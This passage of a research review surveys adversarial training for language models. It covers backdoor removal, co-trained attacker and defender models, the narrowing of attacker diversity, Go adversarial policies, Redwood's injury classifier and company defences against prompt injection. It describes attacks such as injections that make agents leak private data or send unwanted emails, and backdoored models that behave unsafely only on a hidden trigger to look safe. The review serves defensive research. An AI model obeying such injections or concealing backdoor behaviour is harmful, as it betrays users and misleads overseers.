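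The adversarial training used prompts that did not contain the real trigger for the model's unsafe behaviour. Prompts that closely resemble the trigger can still reveal that behaviour, and training then corrects the model on them. But the model can reduce its loss to zero by behaving unsafely only when it sees the exact trigger. This happened in some cases and, according to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), created a false impression of safety. More training on the same kind of prompt would not help, because the attack never produces the exact trigger.

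The experiment shows that a search can stop finding failures while the most serious one remains. Because the researchers put this behaviour in the model, the experiment does not show that ordinary models develop it by themselves.

LAT may get around the missing trigger, because a perturbation might produce the same internal state as the trigger would. Sheshadri and colleagues tested this on five models with backdoors implanted by other researchers. They scored the answers with a reward model that gives safer answers a higher reward. The table shows two of these models, with the trigger present except in the last column.

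| Backdoored model | Before removal | After DPO | After DPO with LAT | After DPO with LAT, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large improvement | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| Smallest reward after LAT | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | 3.9 |

LAT worked far better than DPO alone, which left one backdoor stronger than before. But Sheshadri and colleagues go too far when they write that their results suggest LAT is a solution to the problem in *Sleeper Agents*. They did not test the *Sleeper Agents* models, and in the second row the trigger still lowers the reward by almost four points. They also knew roughly what the hidden behaviour was, which let them aim the perturbations at harmful answers. A defender who suspects a backdoor but doesn't know what it does couldn't aim them this way.

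Later methods often require the defender to know even more. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) assumes that the defender knows the trigger and can add it to any prompt. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) explores a way to relax this assumption by training models with eight different backdoors, removing one at a time, and measuring the effect on the others.

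## Experiments in which the attacker is trained too

Most of the attacks on language models described so far were search procedures that stayed the same while the model changed. Some researchers train the attacker as well. If the attacker found new failures whenever the model learned to resist the old ones, researchers would not have to specify in advance which kinds of attack to look for. In practice, trained attackers tend to settle on a few approaches that work.

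### The training loop

In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) alternately trained two language models, an attacker and a defender. The attacker receives a harmful request and writes a prompt meant to make the defender comply with it. The defender answers, and a third model, GPT-4.1, judges the answer. The attacker trains for ten steps while the defender stays fixed, and then the defender trains while the attacker stays fixed.

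The judge gives each answer three scores from 0 to 10, for how well it matches the request (a), how harmful it is (c) and how detailed it is (d). The attacker's main reward is

A = a(c + d) / 200

An answer with scores of 8, 5 and 7 earns the attacker 0.48, and a refusal earns it almost nothing. The attacker also earns a second reward, with half the weight, for coherent prompts that stay faithful to the request. The defender earns 1 − A on harmful requests. The other half of its training requests are harmless, and on those it earns a reward for relevant and detailed answers.

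Two similar methods serve as comparisons. Self-RedTeam uses one model as both attacker and defender. AdvGame, from *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), trains two models on preferences between pairs of outputs. The table shows attack success on three fixed sets of harmful prompts, with the same 7-billion-weight Qwen model as defender. DAN is a collection of jailbreaks that people had used on real chatbots. The last column comes from XSTest.

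| Training method | Attacker's size | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 95.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 7 billion | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.6% | 82.8% |
| AdvGame | 7 billion | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 81.2% |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | 7 billion | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 95.6% |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | 14 billion | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 93.6% |

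Doubling the attacker's size cut attack success on HarmBench and WildJailbreak by a third or more but hardly changed it on DAN. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that their attacker produced too narrow a range of prompts to prepare the defender for DAN. This is plausible, but they did not test it by varying the range of attacks. AdvGame does much better on DAN, but nobody has compared the diversity of the two attackers. Each row for Bullwinkel and colleagues' method also comes from a single run, and in a separate experiment with three runs, attack success on DAN had a standard deviation of almost six points.

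AdvGame's attacker writes readable text, so the defender never trains on strings like those GCG produces, which no person would write. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, AdvGame training cut the success rate of PAIR, which writes readable prompts, from 45.0% to 7.2% on the Qwen model, but cut GCG's only from 61.6% to 25.3%. Self-RedTeam did slightly better against GCG, at 23.4%.

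### Why a reward for success favours repetition

The training algorithm in several of these studies, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the attacker write several prompts for the same request and compares their rewards. In the simplest version, the reward r is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and each prompt gets an advantage of

(r − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

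Training makes prompts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

Suppose the attacker writes 16 prompts, 12 with approach X and 4 with approach Y. Nine of the X prompts and one of the Y prompts succeed. The mean reward is 0.625, so each success has an advantage of 0.77 and each failure has an advantage of −1.29. The advantages add up to 3.1 for X and −3.1 for Y, so the attacker will use X even more often next time. The successful Y prompt also exposed a real weakness in the defender, but the defender now gets fewer chances to correct it.

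Now suppose both approaches succeed three times in four. The advantages add up to zero for each, so the reward doesn't preserve either. Chance differences between batches can still make Y rarer, and once the attacker stops using Y, it can no longer be rewarded for it. If every prompt succeeds, all the advantages are zero and the reward doesn't push the attacker to try anything new.

The defender could in principle restore the balance by learning to resist X, but only if it learns quickly enough and the attacker keeps trying alternatives in the meantime. Training usually penalises the attacker for moving too far from the original model, which preserves some variety in its attacks but limits what it can learn.

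Bullwinkel and colleagues saw this narrowing in an attacker trained for 200 steps against GPT-4.1. The attacker presented nearly every request as material for fiction and varied only the wording. GPT-4.1 was not being trained, so attacks can narrow even when the defender doesn't learn.

They tried two remedies that keep the attacker's choice of words unpredictable. One adds a bonus for the entropy of the next token, which is high when many different words are likely to come next. The bonus raised the average distance between prompts for the same request from 0.30 to 0.34 but lowered attack success from 83.9% to 73.4%. The prompts had more varied settings but still relied on much the same idea. A 50% larger bonus made the text incoherent. The other remedy adjusts the training updates to keep entropy steady, and it barely changed either distance or success. An attacker can vary its words while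 using only one strategy, so entropy has to be measured over strategies to be of much use.

### Measuring the loss of diversity

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, tracked the decline in attacker diversity over three training runs of 12 rounds each. The attacker was a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, and the defender was Phi-4-mini. In each round, the attacker was updated twice, each time on 16 prompts for each of 96 harmful requests, with a reward of 1 or 0. The defender was then updated once to prefer a short refusal to the harmful answers the attacker had obtained.

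To measure diversity, Tava had the attacker write eight prompts for each of 26 other requests. A separate model turned each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Diversity is the average cosine distance between prompts for the same request, which is 0 if the prompts are identical. The success rates below are against the original defender. The last column gives the share of successful training attacks that used the most common of seven broad strategy types.

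| Run | Distance before training | Distance after | First attack succeeds, before | First attack succeeds, after | Most common strategy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.221 | 0.143 | 4% | 73% | 79% |
| 2 | 0.228 | 0.137 | 0% | 58% | 63% |
| 3 | 0.235 | 0.143 | 0% | 81% | 32% |

All three attackers lost more than a third of their initial spread while becoming far more successful. Early in training, however, the spread was 41% above its initial level in run 1, after one update, and 66% above it in run 2, after two. Researchers who stopped at that point might have concluded that training makes attacks more diverse.

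The distance is an imperfect measure of how many strategies an attacker has. Runs 1 and 3 ended with the same average distance, but one strategy type accounted for 79% of successes in run 1 and only 32% in run 3. Longer prompts also tend to be closer together by this measure, and the prompts roughly doubled in length in two of the runs. When Tava compared prompts of similar length, the attackers kept 67% to 72% of their original spread, compared with 60% to 64% without this correction, so the decline is probably real but smaller than in the main figures. Tava also looked at interim results before deciding when to stop, which makes the agreement between runs look a little stronger than it is.

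The success rate of attacks on the current defender also rose, from about 4% in the first three updates to 40% in the last three, so training put little pressure on the attacker to abandon an approach that worked. Tava did not test the trained defenders on unfamiliar attacks, so the experiment shows that attacks became narrower, but not how much this weakened the defence.

### Rewarding coverage

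Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *DACE*, give the attacker an extra reward for using neglected strategies. They divide attacks into a grid of 12 kinds of harm and 10 styles, which gives 120 cells, and keep an archive of successful attacks. The spread of the archive over the grid is its entropy,

H = −Σ p_b ln p_b

where p_b is the share of archived attacks in cell b. H is zero if all the attacks are in one cell and reaches its maximum, 4.79, if they are spread evenly over all 120. The coverage reward for a new attack is

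max(0, increase in H from adding this attack / largest increase that any cell could give)

Suppose only three cells exist and hold 6, 3 and 1 attacks. Adding an attack to the fullest cell would lower H, so the reward is 0. Adding one to the middle cell would raise H by 0.019, and adding one to the emptiest would raise it by 0.097. Dividing by the largest possible increase gives rewards of 0.19 and 1. Without this division, the reward would shrink as training went on, because a single attack barely changes the entropy of a large archive. Failed attacks earn half the coverage reward, so the attacker still gets some reward for exploring cells where it has not yet succeeded.

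The defender also trains on old attacks from the archive. Each attack has a count of its successes s and failures f in earlier trials, which give an estimated success rate of (1 + s)/(2 + s + f). Both counts shrink by a tenth each round because old results become less reliable as the defender changes. The method mostly replays attacks with high estimates, but the choice is partly random, so attacks with uncertain estimates also get another trial.

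In the last 15 training steps, DACE's attacker used 88% of the cells, compared with 46% for MAGIC, an earlier co-training method. But the entropies were nearly the same, at 3.46 and 3.38, which correspond to about 32 and 29 equally used cells. DACE's attacker therefore used most of the additional cells only rarely. It also labelled its own attacks with a cell, while Yu and colleagues labelled MAGIC's attacks afterwards. An attacker that labels its own attacks could earn the coverage reward by changing the label instead of the attack. Yu and colleagues tried to limit this by first training the attacker on correctly labelled examples, and they checked a sample of its labels after training.

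Tests on four models that neither attacker had trained against give better evidence of variety. Between steps 150 and 300, the success rate of MAGIC's attacker fell from 43.9% to 14.3%, which is less than half the rate of an untrained attacker. The success rate of DACE's attacker rose from 63.5% to 67.7%.

DACE's defenders also resisted unfamiliar attacks better than MAGIC's. On a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, PAIR succeeded 17.8% of the time against DACE's defender and 25.3% against MAGIC's. The rates were 10.3% and 11.3% for GCG, and 42.8% and 54.7% for AutoDAN-Turbo, the most effective automated attack in the comparison. DACE differs from MAGIC in both the coverage reward and the replay of old attacks, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed. Attacks spread over several turns of conversation succeeded against DACE's defender on 79.1% of requests. DACE's own attackers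 succeeded against the defender from the same round only 1.6% to 3.4% of the time, so success rates within the training loop understated the defender's vulnerability to other attacks.

### Mixed results from a diversity loss

A simpler way to encourage variety is to penalise attacks that resemble earlier ones. Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, where they trained only the attacker, which learned to pursue any harmful goal described in words. Their penalty is the average cosine similarity between a new attack and a fixed set of attacks that the attacker wrote before training.

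In one run, the penalty slightly lowered the attacker's success on its training goals, raised its success on new goals and made its successful attacks more diverse than the untrained model's. In another run, with the settings that had worked best without the penalty, training collapsed and the attacker almost never succeeded. Padmakumar and colleagues ran each setting only once and could not explain the difference.

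The balance between the two rewards may be part of the problem. The paper's main text gives the reward for a successful attack as 1.0, but its appendix on diversity gives 0.2 for both runs. If 0.2 is correct, an attacker could earn more for an unusual attack than for a successful one. The penalty also compares new attacks only with the fixed set, so an attacker could avoid it by repeating a single unusual attack.

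Without the penalty, this attacker lost less diversity than the co-training studies would lead one to expect. Its successful attacks were only slightly less varied than the untrained model's, and the more successful trained attackers were also more diverse. A likely reason is that every training prompt told the attacker which example of the goal to pursue and which kind of disguise to use, so the variety came from the prompts and the attacker did not have to discover or maintain it. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest varying the attacker's instructions to preserve diversity, but did not try it.

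### Go programs against new attackers

Experiments on the board game Go offer a clearer test of what happens after training, because the rules determine who has won. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), researchers trained an attacker by having it play against a frozen copy of KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The attacker lured KataGo into building a ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. It won even when KataGo examined up to ten million positions, or "visits", before each move. Amateur players could easily beat the attacker.

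Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, studied three defences. First, KataGo's developer had already added positions from ring attacks to the program's training. Second, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which a defender trained against the latest attacker and the attacker then trained against the new defender. Third, they built a Go program on a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the convolutional networks that other programs use.

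Every defence worked well against the original attacker. Tseng and colleagues trained further attackers against the defended programs, and the table shows the results. More visits make a program stronger, and KataGo is already superhuman at 64 visits.

| Defended program | New attacker | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
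| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Program after nine rounds | Ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Program after nine rounds | Attacker from an earlier starting point | 512 | 81% |
| Program after nine rounds | Attacker from an earlier starting point | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Adapted ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The May 2024 version of KataGo had trained on positions from both of the attacks in the first two rows, but a third attacker won most of its games against it. In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets its opponent capture two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from taking one back. Tseng and colleagues found this attack by starting from an early copy of the original attacker, which had not yet learned to make rings. But when they used the same starting point against the program from the nine rounds, training led to another ring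 attack.

The defences did make attacks harder. The attacker in the sixth row hardly ever won when the program searched more deeply, and *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the study by the research group FAR.AI, reports that the attacker in the second row won only 27% of games at 65,536 visits. But the new attackers took much less computation to train than the programs they beat. Training the gift attacker took 6% as much computation as training KataGo, and training the ninth attacker took 26% as much as training its opponent.

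All nine attackers in the series used rings, because each attacker continued from the previous one. The rings differed mainly in their size, their position and the stones inside them. The final program beat all eight attackers it had trained against but failed against new rings that people find no harder to handle, so the narrow range of attacks cannot fully explain its weakness. It seems to have learned particular shapes instead of the general danger. Training on many more rings might fix this, but finding the attacks already took 18 times as much computation as training against them.

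Ju, Wu and colleagues later combined convolutional and transformer layers in one network in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024). On 24 recorded games by the original attacker, this lowered the estimated probability of a successful attack from 70.4% to 23.9%, but nobody trained a new attacker against the network. The original attacker also won only 2.5% of its games against Tseng and colleagues' vision transformer, but an adapted version then won 78%.

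### What a game can show that judged text cannot

A win in Go proves that the defended program failed, but a recorded success against a text model can be the judge's mistake. Training rewards an attacker for exploiting the judge as much as for exploiting the defender. Bullwinkel and colleagues had to cancel rewards when their attacker answered a harmful request itself instead of getting the defender to answer it. They also gave the defender no reward for answering English requests largely in another script, which might have confused the judge. When Padmakumar and colleagues trained an attacker directly on an automatic detector for one goal, the attacker found more ways to satisfy the detector without achieving the goal.

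In text, even the success rate before training can be uncertain, whereas two researchers who replayed the same game of Go would agree on the winner. For the same untrained Qwen model on WildJailbreak's harmful prompts, Bullwinkel and colleagues list a success rate of 85.9% and Yu and colleagues list 70.1%. This gap of almost 16 points is larger than many of the differences between training methods.

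Two other explanations for a failed defence do not apply in Go. The rules define every move an attacker can make, whereas no one can list all the prompts a chatbot might receive. A Go program also cannot protect itself by refusing to play, whereas a chatbot can become more robust by refusing more requests, including harmless ones. Tseng and colleagues chose Go partly because these conditions should favour the defender. The continued success of new attackers is therefore stronger evidence against the defences.

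The win rates are weak evidence of how often a chatbot would fail, but the same method can be applied to chatbots. After co-training, researchers could freeze the defender, train new attackers against it from several starting points, and report how much computation each needed to succeed. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested their defenders on fixed sets of prompts, which is closer to replaying the original ring attack than to training a new one.

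## Human testers and models in use

People can recognise a failure for themselves, so they are useful attackers when no reliable automatic judge exists, though they are slow.

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at the AI safety group Redwood Research relied mainly on human attackers in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022). Earlier projects, such as those on detecting offensive language, had trained models on examples that people wrote to make them fail, but those failures were usually easy to find. Redwood wanted a system that never failed, as far as anyone could tell.

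### Redwood's injury classifier

The task was to continue a story without adding an injury. One language model was given three sentences of fan fiction and generated a fourth. A smaller model, the classifier, estimated the probability that the new sentence described or implied an injury. The system generated new sentences until one scored below a threshold of about 0.2%.

The team trained a first classifier on ordinary stories, then attacked it in three rounds. In the first, contractors wrote injuries that the classifier scored as safe, and in the second, GPT-3 paraphrased them. In the third, contractors rewrote existing passages with a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements to lower the score. The rounds produced 1,492, 12,514 and 4,904 training examples, respectively. Other contractors labelled them all and judged only 21% of the paraphrases injurious, so the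 classifier had been right about most of the rest.

Before adversarial training, contractors took an average of 20 minutes to find a failure unaided and 13 minutes with the tool. Afterwards, they took 44 minutes unaided and 26 with the tool. The tool made them 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast. Ziegler and colleagues had reported a tenfold effect in an earlier version of the paper, based on an informal test with one contractor.

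Adversarial training made no measurable difference on ordinary stories. The first and last classifiers each missed 2 of 2,447 injuries. About 3 in 100,000 sentences the first classifier accepted were failures, so people would have to label over 300,000 of them to find ten failures. The time it takes to find a failure is easier to measure, but it depends on who is looking and what they look for.

### Why serious failures remained

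After publication, a team member spent about 40 minutes using the tool to write a sentence in which a character's eyes explode and he dies. The classifier gave the sentence a 0.10% probability of injury, low enough to accept it. Ziegler, posting as dmz (2022) in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, wrote that the classifier was not adversarially robust and that Redwood's original announcement had been too positive.

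The contractors' objective was part of the problem. They had to push the score as low as possible while keeping the passage injurious, which led them to borderline cases, such as a vague hint that someone had died earlier. Training on these cases did not remove the blatant failures. Contractors could also submit an example once its score fell below 5%, although the finished system rejected anything above about 0.2%, so some training examples may have been passages the system would have blocked anyway.

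Many contractors also found a simple tactic and kept using it. The team updated the classifier only once while collecting examples with the tool, and the time per example then rose from 13 to 22 minutes. dmz argues that frequent updates would have forced contractors to find new tactics. He also suspects that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of the contractors' examples.

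Better attacks might not have been enough, however, because the classifier was too small to learn much from the attacks it was trained on. At a cut-off of 50%, it still classified over 99% of held-out tool-assisted examples as harmless, although people had labelled most of them injurious. The study's results cannot separate the effect of poor training attacks from the effect of a weak model.

In a comment on the post, Quintin Pope showed that GPT-3 could recognise the exploding-eyes injury when asked to work through the text step by step. Nate Thomas of Redwood replied that the example targeted a different model. A fair test would have used the same tools to attack GPT-3.

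Redwood next worked on simpler tasks that could be checked automatically, which made rounds of attack and training much faster. Companies later used similar rounds to protect AI agents from prompt injection.

### Google DeepMind's training of Gemini 2.5

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed company account. The team designed attacks to make Gemini send a user's private information to an attacker. TAP and Actor Critic search for injections in natural language, while Beam Search produces strings of random tokens. The team used successful injections from all three to generate thousands more, and paired them with safe responses for fine-tuning. It also used reinforcement learning.

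The training data included attacks through an email tool but none through a calendar tool. To test Gemini 2.5, the team reran the three searches on the trained model, so the evaluation attacks were adaptive. The table shows how often the best injection from each search stole a passport number.

| Attack | Tool | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | Email | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Actor Critic | Email | 66.2% | 40.8% |
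| Beam Search | Email | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| TAP | Calendar | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor Critic | Calendar | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | Calendar | 98.6% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues summarise this as an average reduction of about 47%, which is the mean fall in percentage points. Beam Search accounts for most of it. Its success rate fell by an average of 85 points, compared with 29 for the two natural-language attacks.

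The model looked much more robust on a fixed test of 1,799 prompts with injections made for Gemini 2.0, where attack success fell from 92% to 18%. None of the five tools in that test appeared in the adversarial training data either, so unfamiliar tools alone cannot explain the 94.6% in the table. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they would have overestimated the model's robustness without adaptive attacks.

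The comparison does not isolate the effect of adversarial training, because Gemini 2.5 differs from 2.0 in many other ways. Shi and colleagues suspect that Gemini 2.5's greater capability made natural-language attacks more effective. If so, the table understates the benefit of training. It could also overstate the benefit, because the same search methods generated both the training and the test attacks. Shi and colleagues write that protection against unknown attacks cannot be quantified.

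In the calendar test, a warning in the prompt lowered TAP's success rate more than training did. The rate fell to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0 with the warning alone, and to 6.2% on the trained Gemini 2.5 with the warning added. But the warning told the model not to reveal private information, which would get in the way of users who want to share some. Shi and colleagues also think it may fail against attacks with more steps than those they tested.

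### OpenAI's trained attacker

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a language model trained by reinforcement learning to attack the agent in the Atlas browser. Before choosing an injection, this attacker can test versions in a simulator and read the agent's private reasoning, which outside attackers cannot see. In one case, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, but an email in the user's inbox made the agent send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive instead.

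OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against this attacker, concentrating on the attacks that still worked, and released it to all Atlas users. It strengthened other safeguards in the same update. The account gives no success rates from before or after, so readers can't tell how much the training helped. It also doesn't report whether OpenAI trained a fresh attacker against the new agent.

In June 2026, the security company LayerX bypassed the guardrails of several AI browsers, including Atlas (Mascellino, 2026, *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*). In September, OpenAI disclosed that its GPT-Red system had found injections that agents copied into their emails and files (Cross, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*). This happened only in simulations, and OpenAI plans to train future models against it. Both cases show that failures remained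 after the earlier update, but not whether they had become rarer.

### Anthropic's changing tests

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that it had trained Claude with reinforcement learning on simulated web pages containing prompt injections, rewarding the model for refusing to follow them. Anthropic then tested Claude Opus 4.5 with an attack that combined known techniques and adapted across 100 attempts in each test environment. The attack succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone and 1.4% of the time with new safeguards, which included classifiers that scan web content.

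These rates appear to be shares of individual attempts, so a persistent attacker would succeed more often. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a separate benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, in which attacks succeeded in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed 99% of the time. Some cases must therefore be much harder to break than others.

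By 2026, Anthropic was training Claude on a library of attacks from automated attackers, outside testers and monitoring of real use. According to *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, the company adds any attack that succeeds against a current model to the library and uses it to inform later training. No attack in the original browser test succeeded against Opus 5, so Anthropic replaced that test with stronger attacks from professional testers.

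| Test | Opus 4.5 alone | Opus 4.5 with November 2025 safeguards | Opus 5 alone | Opus 5 with 2026 safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original automated attacks | 8.0% | 1.4% | 0% | – |
| Professional testers' attacks | 17.6% | 16.7% | 3.8% | 0% |

The November safeguards removed more than 80% of successful attacks in the original test but only about 5% in the new one. Anthropic also changed the grading and the models' reasoning settings between the tests, but those changes are unlikely to explain such a large difference. The safeguards were probably better suited to the original attacks. The 0% in the last column could also rise when testers find new attacks. Anthropic does not state whether the current attacks adapted to each model and its safeguards.

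Opus 5 alone does much better than Opus 4.5 alone in the new test, but the models differ in far more than their adversarial training. Newer models also vary widely. In a test from Anthropic's system card for Opus 5, attack success rates without safeguards were 31.5% for Opus 4.8, 29.7% for Mythos 5, 3.7% for Opus 5 and 0.9% for Sonnet 5. Nobody outside the company can tell what caused these gaps without details of how the models' training differed.

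Attack success also depends on the setting. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Opus 4.6 never succeeded in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with safeguards. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successes against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, that result would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%.

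### Attacks outside company tests

*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents in different ways within ten days in July 2026, and that one of their targets was Claude's Chrome extension. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites where criminals had hidden text meant to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

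Such reports are good evidence that an attack is possible, and they don't depend on a company's choice of test. But researchers publish their successes and rarely count failed attempts, so the reports usually give no success rate. A company that monitors its users' traffic can count the attacks it detects but not the ones it misses.

### Comparison with the laboratory experiments

The company results agree with laboratory findings that testing with fixed attacks overstates robustness. The overstatement was even larger in Chen and colleagues' prompt-injection experiments than for Gemini. Shi and colleagues suspect something like gradient masking in some of the eight add-on defences they tested on Gemini 2.0. In 8 of 24 comparisons, attacks optimised against the defended model did worse than attacks carried over from the undefended one.

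Repetition is another common problem. Redwood's contractors reused their tactics, much as trained attackers do. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports research in which training on more injections left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection may be mostly one attack repeated. The number of different weaknesses Anthropic's library covers therefore matters more than its size, but Anthropic does not report that number.

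In 2025, Anthropic wrote that human researchers consistently outperformed automated systems at finding creative attacks, while OpenAI wrote that its trained attacker had found strategies its human testers had missed. Both claims could be true, because the companies used different attackers and neither published a direct comparison.

The percentages companies report can't be compared with robust accuracy on images, or even with each other. An image benchmark fixes the perturbation set and uses public test data. Each company, however, chooses its own tasks, number of attempts and definition of success, and keeps most of its attacks private. To isolate the effect of adversarial training, a company would have to train the same model with and without it, keep all other safeguards the same, and let outside attackers adapt to both versions.

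A loop that trains on every successful attack also runs out of new examples when its attackers stop succeeding. In Montasser and colleagues' theory, a learner can safely stop at that point only if the attacker is perfect. Redwood's contractors were not perfect, since a researcher who searched differently found a far worse failure than they had.
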